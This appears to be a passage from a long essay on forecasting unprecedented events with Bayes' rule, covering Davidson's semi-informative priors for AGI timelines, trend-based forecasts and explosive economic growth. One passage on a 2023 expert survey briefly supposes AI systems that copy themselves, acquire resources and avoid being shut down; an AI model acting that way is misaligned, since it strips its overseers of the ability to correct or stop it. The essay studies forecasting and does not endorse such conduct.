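Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, then the possibility of a flawed argument alone contributes a one in a million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's figure.

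The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), and for the collider Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. A forecaster with a record of zero is better off, because that record still supports a probability if a more detailed argument fails. Suppose a detailed argument gives our machine a one in a million chance of arriving this decade, the record alone gives 2%, and the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong. The forecast is then about 0.1%, a twentieth of the record's figure, and it can't fall much further unless the argument becomes more reliable.

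Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. According to one statistical model, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction catches only the serious errors that somebody notices. An argument's theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing about radioactive heat. Its model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The arithmetic can also be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

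The safety case for an earlier American collider put the risk from one kind of exotic matter at less than 2 in a billion a year. The calculation took about thirty steps, so if each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. When the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored the selection effect in the Earth's survival. They repaired it and found a lower risk, less than one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A) needs its own estimate.

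If an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is unreliable, it is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because nearly every other possible value is higher. For the same reason, allowing for error lowers estimates close to 100% and barely changes an estimate of 10%. Some very small estimates can still be trusted, such as a chance below one in a million of winning a lottery, because we know how the draw works. Separate arguments can also support each other. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider relied partly on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate and partly on the survival of dense stars that cosmic rays have been striking for ages, so a flaw in the theory of evaporation would not have invalidated it.

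### Do unprecedented claims need stronger evidence?

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, applies it to the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they are many times more intelligent than people. That would take a long period of accelerating growth, and Thorstad argues that it isn't enough to show that such growth is possible or to offer a few suggestive reasons to expect it. Rapid growth often levels off. In 1960 a well-known model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

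This is a good reason to start with a low probability. But Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, and on that definition the maxim adds nothing to Bayes' rule. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) calls the maxim "essentially a paraphrasing of Bayes's Theorem". The forecaster in the prototype example has already met its demand by starting at 2%, because reaching even odds from there takes a likelihood ratio of 49. A forecaster who starts at 2% because the machine has no precedent, and then cuts the prototype's likelihood ratio from 20 to 2 for the same reason, counts the missing precedent twice and ends up at 4% instead of 29%.

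The burden of proof should depend on how much evidence supports the prior. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) notes that physicists would want overwhelming evidence before accepting that a particle collision had violated the conservation of energy. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) argues that a prior that strong needs a large amount of earlier data, which researchers at the frontier of knowledge usually don't have. On Laplace's figures, it would take a likelihood ratio of 1.8 million to raise the probability that the sun won't rise tomorrow to 50%, compared with 51 for an event that has been absent for fifty years.

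In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to work out the burden of proof for his own forecasts. He gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a two-in-three chance by 2100. He says his first reaction to such forecasts was that they were too wild, and suggests that this reaction usually rests on a simple argument that can be restated as a prior. For example, anyone who says their startup will be the next Google has to explain what sets it apart from the huge number of startups that never came close.

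One such argument concerns Karnofsky's claim that this may be the most important century in history, which he gives a 15–30% chance. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and only one can be the most important. That gives a prior between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky argues for 1 in 1,000, partly because civilisation is so young and has changed so fast. He accepts that this still leaves a gap of about a hundredfold. In odds form, his other evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of between about 180 and 430. If he had to start from 1 in 100,000, the ratio would need to be a hundred times larger. He also can't count the speed of recent change as further evidence, because he has already used it to raise the prior.

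Karnofsky also objects to scepticism that is too general. He argues that some people presumably do live in the most important century, and that we should distrust any reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. That is true, but the same reasoning would give the right answer to people in the other 999 centuries. The objection works only against sceptics whom no realistic evidence could persuade.

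Others would wait until a mature field of experts agrees. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky replies that there may not be time to wait, and that if everyone ignored ideas without expert backing, no true idea could move from the fringe to acceptance. A forecaster can treat the missing consensus like any other missing sign, by asking how likely it is that experts would have agreed by now if the claim were true. If hardly anyone has studied the question, the lack of consensus is only weak evidence against the claim.

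One good reason to discount reports of unprecedented events is that they may be unusually unreliable. Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, considers a long run of reports that something ordinary happened, followed by a single report of something new. The long run shows that the new event is rare, but because its reports all agree, it also shows that witnesses rarely make mistakes. The single report therefore means that either a rare event or a rare mistake has occurred, and Palonen finds the two about equally likely. If three earlier reports of the new event turned out to be false, the probability that it has now happened falls to roughly 20%.

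This assumes that witnesses are no more likely to be wrong about new events than about ordinary ones. But a company seeking investors has far more reason to announce a false breakthrough than to hide a real one. So the forecaster should check how often such announcements have been false and use that rate to set the likelihood ratio.

Preparing for an event takes much less evidence than believing it will happen, since a cheap precaution can be worth taking even if the event has only a 2% chance of happening. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings about the space shuttle Challenger, which also had no large statistical trials behind them.

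### Waiting for an agreed warning

People who accept all this may still want to wait for a clear sign. Yudkowsky argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that there may never be one. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm matters mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expects every sign of approaching AGI to be like the smoke, which people can always explain away. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence.

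Yudkowsky adds that even insiders can fail to foresee advances in their own field. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Most of the panelists thought AGI was very far off, but after a silence only two offered an answer.

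Suppose an agreed warning almost never comes unless the event is near. If it comes before 90% of such events, its absence is strong evidence against the event and lowers a 2% forecast to 0.2%. If it comes before only 20% of them, the forecast falls to 1.6%. If Yudkowsky is right that it never comes, its absence is not evidence either way, and the forecast stays at 2%.

Grace (2021) objects that people don't usually wait for an alarm, even in a fire. In a rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks people respond to most dangers gradually, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. She accepts that fear of looking foolish slows this response but doesn't think it prevents it. She expects the evidence about AI to keep changing until AGI arrives.

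Grace's account suits a forecaster better, because evidence can be useful long before everyone agrees about it. The discovery of uranium's spare neutrons was a strong reason to raise the odds, even though Fermi's doubts in 1939 show that not everyone took it as a warning. Yudkowsky may well be right that no sign will settle the argument about AGI, but some signs can still be informative. Anyone who denied this would also have to stop citing signs in favour of AGI.

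### What to write down

A written forecast should let a stranger redo the calculation and later say whether it was right. It needs to include:

- the event, described precisely enough for someone else to judge whether it has happened, and the deadline;
- the starting probability, with the reference class and the unit of trial behind it;
- each piece of evidence, with how likely it would be if the event were coming and if it weren't, and any overlap with the other evidence or the starting probability;
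- the weight on each model, if there is more than one, and what each model gives on its own;
- the chance that the main argument is wrong, and the forecast if it is;
- how much of the uncertainty is ignorance that more research could remove, a distinction that CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* urges on people who estimate the risks of AI.

It also helps to say which readers should remain unconvinced. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) describes how to work backwards from a finding to the prior that would make it unpersuasive. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20, anyone whose prior was below 1 in 21 (about 4.8%) should still think that the event probably won't happen.

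Finally, the forecast should state which future events would change it, and by how much. In 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked this of 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe this century and 11 who were sceptical. One question was how their estimates of the risk would change if evaluators found by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. One worried participant would go from 22.9% to 30.5%, a ratio of only about 1.5. That participant already gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and would drop to 19.4% if evaluators found no such thing.

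## Working the method through for human-level AI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) is the fullest attempt yet to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the fact that nobody has built it. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only a yearly update on how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists yet. He asks how likely that person, in 2021, should think it is that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036.

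His answer was about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. The data stop in 2020, so the forecast is partly out of date, but anyone can rerun the method with later dates.

### The four inputs

Davidson starts with Laplace's rule. AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of 16 more years of failure is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

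But the same rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and a rule that starts out so optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 failures. He therefore replaced its fixed assumptions with four inputs that a forecaster can choose:

- the first-trial probability, *f*, which is the chance of success on the very first trial (1/2 in Laplace's rule);
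- the number of virtual successes, *v*, which sets how slowly the forecaster moves away from *f* as failures build up (1 in Laplace's rule);
- the start date, from which failures begin to count;
- the definition of a trial, such as a year or a given amount of research.

The forecaster adds an imaginary record to the real one, as with Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors. Here the imaginary record has *v* successes in *v*/*f* trials, a success rate of *f*. After *n* real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is therefore *v*/(*n* + *v*/*f*).

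With *f* = 1/2 and *v* = 1, this is Laplace's 1/(*n*+2). With Davidson's preferred *f* of 1/300, it is 1/(*n*+300), or 1 in 364 after 64 failures. When *v* is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials simplifies to *m*/(*n* + 1/*f* + *m* − 1). For the sixteen years to 2036, that is 16/379, or 4.2%.

With *v* = 1, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of success within the first 100 years and a 50% chance within 299.

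The number of virtual successes matters less, at least within the range he considers reasonable. Suppose someone gives the first year a 1 in 100 chance and then sees fifty failures. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in 150. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1 in 600, and with ten it falls only to 1 in 105. He thinks fifty failures should lower such a person's estimate but not greatly surprise them, so he prefers values between ½ and 1. At *f* = 1/300, choosing ½ instead of 1 lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%.

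The start date also makes little difference when *f* is low. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain might have, raises the forecast to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would cut it to 0.2% if every year counted equally, but that would treat a year in the Bronze Age as just as good an opportunity to build AGI as 2020. When Davidson weights each year by how fast technology was advancing, the seven thousand years before 1956 amount to only 139 modern ones, and the forecast is 3.1%.

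### Choosing the first-trial probability

The forecast depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising *f* from 1/3000 to 1/50 moves the calendar-year forecast from 0.5% to 12%. Davidson derived a value of *f* from each of four reference classes by working backwards from how often such things succeed.

The reference class he considers most relevant is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and that experts think are feasible. He lists 11 successes of science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out projects that failed, he assumes a lower chance of success, 25% in the first hundred years, which implies a 1/300 chance in the first year. An optimist who expects even odds within fifty years would get 1/50. He thinks it would be hard to defend giving such a field less than a 3% chance in a century, so his lower bound is about 1/3000.

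He drew upper limits from two other classes. If technology has transformed work and society twice in history, and such changes are more frequent when technology advances faster, the yearly chance of another is about 1 in 130, and the chance of AGI in particular should be lower. He also applied the method to other technologies. Researchers in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten that could transform the world, and he expected fewer than one to arrive every twenty years, which suggested keeping *f* below 1/100.

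The last class was famous mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts had found that each had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. This class had the best data, but he considered it the least relevant.

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He calls all these arguments weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, likewise describes the choice of reference classes as the most important part of it. (The guide gives his best guess for *f* as 4%, but 4% is the forecast for 2036 that results from an *f* of 1/300.)

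He also chose these numbers after 64 years in which nobody had built AGI, and has since conceded that knowing this may have made his range too low. If it did, he counted the same failures twice, once in the prior and again in the update.

### Counting research and computing power

Because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly, Davidson tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, rather than as a calendar year. Each trial then takes more work than the one before, which allows for ideas getting harder to find. A field that grows at a steady rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more.

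To put this on the same scale as the calendar version, he assumed that his value of *f* suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11%. At that rate, one calendar year contains as many trials as two and a half years in an ordinary field, so the 64 years of failure become about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years ahead become 40. The same formula gives 40/(159 + 300 + 39), or 8%. Faster growth adds both past failures and future chances of success, but when *f* is low the extra chances matter more.

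His third definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. To use it, he had to convert between research and computing power. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about five and a half doublings. The total amount of AI research roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

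The forecast then depends on how large training runs will become. The forecast is 7% if companies spend $100 million on the largest run by 2036, and 13% if they spend $100 billion. He averaged these with versions based on how much computation a brain does while a person grows up, or all animal brains did during evolution, and got 15%. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so companies reached the cautious spending figure about thirteen years early.

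| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the definitions by giving each a starting weight of 30% and putting the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then used Bayes' rule to shift weight away from the versions that had given AGI the highest probability of arriving by 2020. The resulting probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With his most cautious settings the figures are 1% and 5%, and with his boldest they are 18% and 35%.

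When a forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible, a more optimistic choice of *f* can lower the forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and counts in calendar years. With *f* = 1/300, the failures raise that probability only to 23%. With *f* = 1/10, they raise it to 67%, because AGI should have arrived long ago if it were possible and that easy. The forecast for 2036 is then 5.9%, compared with 7.9% for *f* = 1/50.

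### What the failures are worth

People often argue that AGI is very unlikely to come soon because researchers have promised it for decades without delivering it. The table applies the method to this argument, using calendar years from 1956 and one virtual success. The second column shows each forecaster's starting forecast for a sixteen-year period, before any failures, and the third shows the forecast for 2036 after 64 failures. The last column repeats the calculation for the end of 2026.

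| First-trial probability | Sixteen years, no failures yet | Sixteen years, after 64 failures | Ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.53% | 0.52% | 0.3% |

The failures sharply lower Laplace's forecast but barely change the sceptic's. Someone who started at 1/1000 goes from 1.6% to 1.5%, so nearly all of that scepticism was there before anyone had tried. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 is weak evidence for a low forecast. In his framework, a figure below about 5% for 2036 comes mainly from a belief, which someone could have held in 1956, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. It could also come from evidence that the framework leaves out. The failures do count against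 confidence that AGI is close, since no value of *f* can raise the calendar-year forecast above about 20%.

This conclusion depends more on *v* than Davidson suggests. With *f* = 1/100, a forecaster with a tenth of a virtual success would give AGI a 2% chance by 2036, while one with a full virtual success would give it 8.9%. The first forecaster started out believing AGI would be either quite easy or extremely hard, and 64 failures have nearly ruled out the first possibility. Davidson thinks nobody had good grounds for that belief in 1956. He may be right, but a sceptic who did hold it could properly cite the failures as the main reason for a low forecast.

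### Six more failures

By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. With *f* = 1/300 the forecast is 10/379, or 2.6%, and Laplace's rule gives 10/81, or 12%. At the end of 2020 the fractions were 16/379 and 16/81. The denominators are the same, so the forecasts fall only because six of the sixteen years will have passed. With *f* = 1/300, a forecast that always looks ten years ahead would fall from 2.68% to 2.64% over the same period.

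The version that counts research gives 5.0% if the field has kept growing at 11% a year. Davidson also calculated that his overall figure should fall from 8.0% to 4.6% for anyone who can rule out AGI arriving before the end of 2025.

During those six years, AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis under a mathematician's guidance. The person in isolation would know nothing about this. Apart from the figures for researchers and computing power, they would learn only that nobody had built AGI in 2026, just as nobody had in 1957.

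That is still correct by Davidson's definition. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which its staff tried six recent models on tasks from their own jobs. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

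The same month, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* that its agents could complete, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That is far short of being able to do virtually any cognitive task, but the figure was up from 23% in March.

A method that records only success or failure treats a model that can do half of a researcher's short tasks the same as a 1950s program that could do none of them. Bayes' rule can account for the difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that models would be at least this capable by now if AGI is going to arrive by 2036, and a 5% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then ten, which raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 21%.

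The 5% is open to dispute. AI has impressed people before without AGI following, and a sceptic might say that abilities like these would appear a quarter of the time even if AGI were many decades away. The ratio would then be two and the forecast 5%. But anyone arguing for either figure has to look at what the models do, and the count of failed years doesn't help with that.

### Critics and replies

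The most basic objection is that attempts to build AGI are not like lottery draws. In a discussion of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that attempts at any particular invention have almost no chance of success until the necessary materials and knowledge exist, after which success soon becomes almost inevitable. On this view, it is unclear which trial counts as the first, and its probability of success is a poor guide to that of later trials.

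Another reader gave the counterexample of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials for the filament of his light bulb. If he had tried carbonised cotton thread earlier, it would have worked earlier, so each test was something like a lottery ticket. The critic replied that Edison's tests were a short episode near the end of a long history. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric bulb in centuries of trying, and Edison's bulb came decades after the first working prototypes.

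The critic is right about the history, but that matters less to the forecast than one might expect. Davidson accepts that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, and tried models in which AGI needs several separate breakthroughs. In these, the chance of success starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He set each model, like his basic version, to give a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years. The forecast for 2036 was 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% in the basic version. The forecasts are higher because the hundred-year total is fixed, so lowering the chances in the 1950s and 1960s raises them in later decades.

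These models make no assumption about how many breakthroughs are still missing. Suppose a forecaster knows that three are missing, applies Laplace's rule to each, and treats them as independent. The chance of getting all three by 2036 is then only 0.8%. But independence is a very strong assumption. It implies that even if a field had already made 997 of 1,000 necessary breakthroughs, a forecaster would have no reason to expect the last three to be any easier.

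The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who were outside reviewers of the report before publication, also questioned the constant-chance assumption and thought the results looked too precise. Davidson agrees that only the first significant figure means anything, though he usually gives two.

The computer scientist Joe Halpern called the report the most serious attempt at the question that he had seen, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He suspected that ten clever people could think of many more relevant factors, such as that a government might turn against AI research or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI. He also objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single number. He preferred to keep a set of probabilities, each with its own weight, and choose actions that limit regret.

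In reply, Davidson worked through a case in which this changes the decision. Suppose investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. One of five equally plausible models predicts that AGI is near. The average value of investing is then 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises the average doesn't invest. But not investing could turn out worse than investing by 2, while investing could turn out worse than not investing by only 1, so someone who wants to limit their worst regret invests. He left such questions out because answering them would have required estimating the value of every possible action.

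The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, complained about presentation, contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them and force readers to search for them. The complaint has some substance, because a reader who looks only at the summary would not learn that the choice of a field's normal growth rate accounts for most of the difference between the calendar and research versions. Davidson took 4.3%, which gives a central forecast of about 8% for trials measured in research. If he had used 8.6%, which is at the high end for individual fields, the forecast would have been 5.1%.

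Others worry that the method would give a sizeable probability to anything, including alchemists finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs would differ. People started looking for the stone long ago, hardly anyone is looking now, and there are good reasons to think it impossible, whereas the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. This is a fair defence, but it also confirms that the method's results depend mostly on the inputs.

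### Forecasts built on trends

In 2021 the main alternative to this method gave only slightly higher probabilities for the coming decades. For that alternative, Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, then estimated when someone could afford it.

The calendar version, rerun at the end of 2026, gives a 1.1% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Forecasts based on current trends are now far higher. Half of the 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. *AI 2027* described events for the end of 2027 that would happen around the end of 2028 at 75% of its pace, which is its co-authors' latest estimate of actual progress. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's target is weaker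 evidence than a forecast.

One popular trend is the length of tasks that AI can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR timed skilled people on software tasks and checked which ones AI models could complete with a 50% success rate. The length of those tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Suppose models can now do tasks that take a person one working day. A working year is about 250 times as long, or about eight doublings, so at that pace models would reach year-long tasks in the summer of 2031. Even if each doubling took twice as long, they would get there by early 2036.

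Davidson would not object to this kind of reasoning. He says his framework is less useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip. The disagreement between a forecast of 2.6% and one of 50% or more therefore depends on whether anyone has a reliable measure of the distance to AGI, and has little to do with how to count failures since 1956.

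One reason to doubt it is that software tasks are unusually easy to check automatically, so they are easier to train on than most human work. Epoch's test also showed that standard scores can be a poor measure of real work, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on its index of benchmarks but scored 17 points apart on its own tasks. A trend in test scores could continue for years while models keep failing at whatever the tests omit. But people have pointed to such gaps throughout a period in which most forecasters underestimated AI's progress.

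A forecaster who finds both approaches partly convincing can take a weighted average of them. Suppose a trend-based model gives AGI a 70% chance by the end of 2036, and the calendar version gives 2.6%. With a quarter of the weight on the trend-based model, the forecast is 19%, close to the 21% that came from a likelihood ratio of ten. Raising that weight from 10% to 50% moves the forecast from 9% to 36%. Changing the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/1000 lowers the forecast by less than two percentage points at either weight.

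## Weighing the argument against explosive growth and AI catastrophe

Even people who expect human-level AI disagree about what would follow. Some economists think it could make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, and some AI researchers think it could kill everyone or take control from humanity. Critics of both claims reply that nothing like either outcome has ever happened.

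### Growth of 30% a year

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. At 30% a year, the economy doubles every 2.6 years, compared with about every 23 years at today's rate of roughly 3%.

The case against explosive growth rests on the last 150 years. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers all spread during that time, and the pace hardly changed. No country has kept up growth of much more than 10% a year, not even China while it was adopting technology from richer countries.

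The case for explosive growth uses a much longer record. World growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Davidson points out that someone in 1750 who ruled out 3% growth because nobody had ever seen it would have been wrong, and so would someone in 5000 BC who ruled out 0.3%. That is a fair warning, though he picked two moments just before this reasoning failed, and ruling out unprecedented growth would have worked well in most lifetimes before 1750.

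Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. Its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. But the curve implies that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year, and growth averaged about 3.5% over the twenty years before Davidson's report. Davidson adjusted the model to start from the actual rate, which delayed explosive growth by about forty years. He also refitted Roodman's curve to shorter records. If the data start in 1300 or earlier, the curve puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 above 50%. Later starting dates push the median date back.

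In 2000, Robin Hanson, the economist who later reviewed Davidson's AGI report, had divided the past differently, into three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied world output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings. If a fourth mode followed the same pattern, the economy would double in days.

The table shows what a forecaster at the end of 2026 would conclude from each interpretation of history. The first two rows use Sevilla and Erdil's formula for an event that has never happened, and the last two use the standard formula for recurring events.

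| Record | What happened in it | Chance of the next case by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading economies, last 150 years | No lasting change of pace | 33% |
| World economy, last 12,000 years | No growth of 30% a year | 0.6% |
| World economy, last 7,000 years | Two tenfold rises in growth | 2% |
| World economy, counted in doublings | A new mode about every eight doublings | 33% |

The rows do not all describe the same event. A lasting change of pace could be a slowdown, or a rise in growth from 2% to 4%, so the first row is no reason to expect 30% growth. But it shows that 150 steady years are too few to rule out a change by 2100. The last two rows are based on nearly the same history, but their estimates differ by a factor of sixteen because one measures that history in years and the other in growth.

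Experts' forecasts may also depend on which period of history they consider. In a survey that Davidson cites, every economist gave at least a 90% chance that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and nothing earlier.

### Why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up

To choose between these periods, a forecaster needs to know why growth accelerated. Davidson favors an explanation based on a feedback loop. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food and goods, and these supported more people. From about 1880, families in developed countries had fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output no longer led to more people, which broke the loop, and growth settled at a steady rate.

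Some evidence supports the idea that larger populations develop technology faster. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that rising seas had cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their starting populations. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so the chance of a perfect match by luck is 1 in 120. But larger regions also had more kinds of crops and animals, and five cases are too few to separate these causes.

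The main rival to the view that growth has accelerated throughout history is that the growth rate was roughly flat for thousands of years, then rose once, gradually, between about 1500 and 1900. If so, history still offers a precedent for explosive growth, but a weaker one than continuing acceleration would. Estimates of output before 1500 are too poor to settle which view is right.

If Davidson is right about the loop, AI that could do nearly all human work would restore it, because companies could spend extra output on more AI workers. Electricity and computers made workers more productive, but nobody could use the profits to make more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, accept the argument from precedent for technology in general, and would not expect explosive growth even from cheap fusion power. They think AI that can replace workers is an exception,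 because almost every standard growth model allows for explosive growth once such AI exists.

One of their calculations assumes no further technological progress. Suppose a computer needs 10^15 operations a second to match a human brain. At the prices they used, a digital worker would cost about $15,000, and the economy would grow by 30% a year if people invested at least 20% of output. Rich countries have often saved that much. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that fast. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take roughly eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and any rise in chip prices from higher demand.

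Agreement among many growth models is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models share the assumption that AI workers can replace human ones nearly everywhere. Economists built these models to describe economies in which that was false.

### The objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including the lack of precedent, and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. The stronger objections concern tasks that AI cannot do and inputs that it cannot get enough of.

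Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks very cheaply and people still have to do the other 10%. If the economy depends moderately on having every task done, output could rise a hundredfold as people moved into the remaining work. If people have to do 25% of tasks, and the economy depends more heavily on every task, the rise is only eightfold. Whether either rise is explosive depends on its speed. For growth to average at least 30% a year, a hundredfold rise has to happen within about seventeen years and an eightfold one within eight. These figures assume practically unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computers in the world at the time could run at most 100 million digital workers.

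For bottlenecks such as land and energy, they used the same formula as in the first two rows of the table, but counted tenfold increases in the growth rate instead of years. The growth rate had risen by about one and a half of these increases between the farming era and the point when slower population growth held it back. That gives a 1/(1.5+1) = 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. They then lowered this estimate, partly because the world uses only about a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

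Explosive growth may be unlikely even if no single obstacle is likely to prevent it. If four obstacles each had a 20% chance of preventing it, and they were independent, the chance that at least one did would be 59%. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the obstacles are related, since AI capable of overcoming one would probably help with the others, so the true figure would be lower. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work, and that any estimate under 20% is unreasonably low.

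### How far the growth record should move a forecast

For an ordinary new technology, the lack of precedent should keep the estimated probability of 30% annual growth by 2100 at around 2% or less. If AI can do nearly all human work, the lack of precedent should mainly limit trust in growth models, because nobody has tested them in such an economy.

Suppose the models imply an 80% chance of explosive growth once such AI exists, and the long record implies a 2% chance if the models are wrong. A forecaster who thinks the models have an even chance of being right gets 41%, so the lack of precedent cuts the estimate roughly in half. To get below 20%, the forecaster must think the models have less than a 23% chance of being right. That much scepticism is reasonable, given how often economic models fail outside the conditions they were built for.

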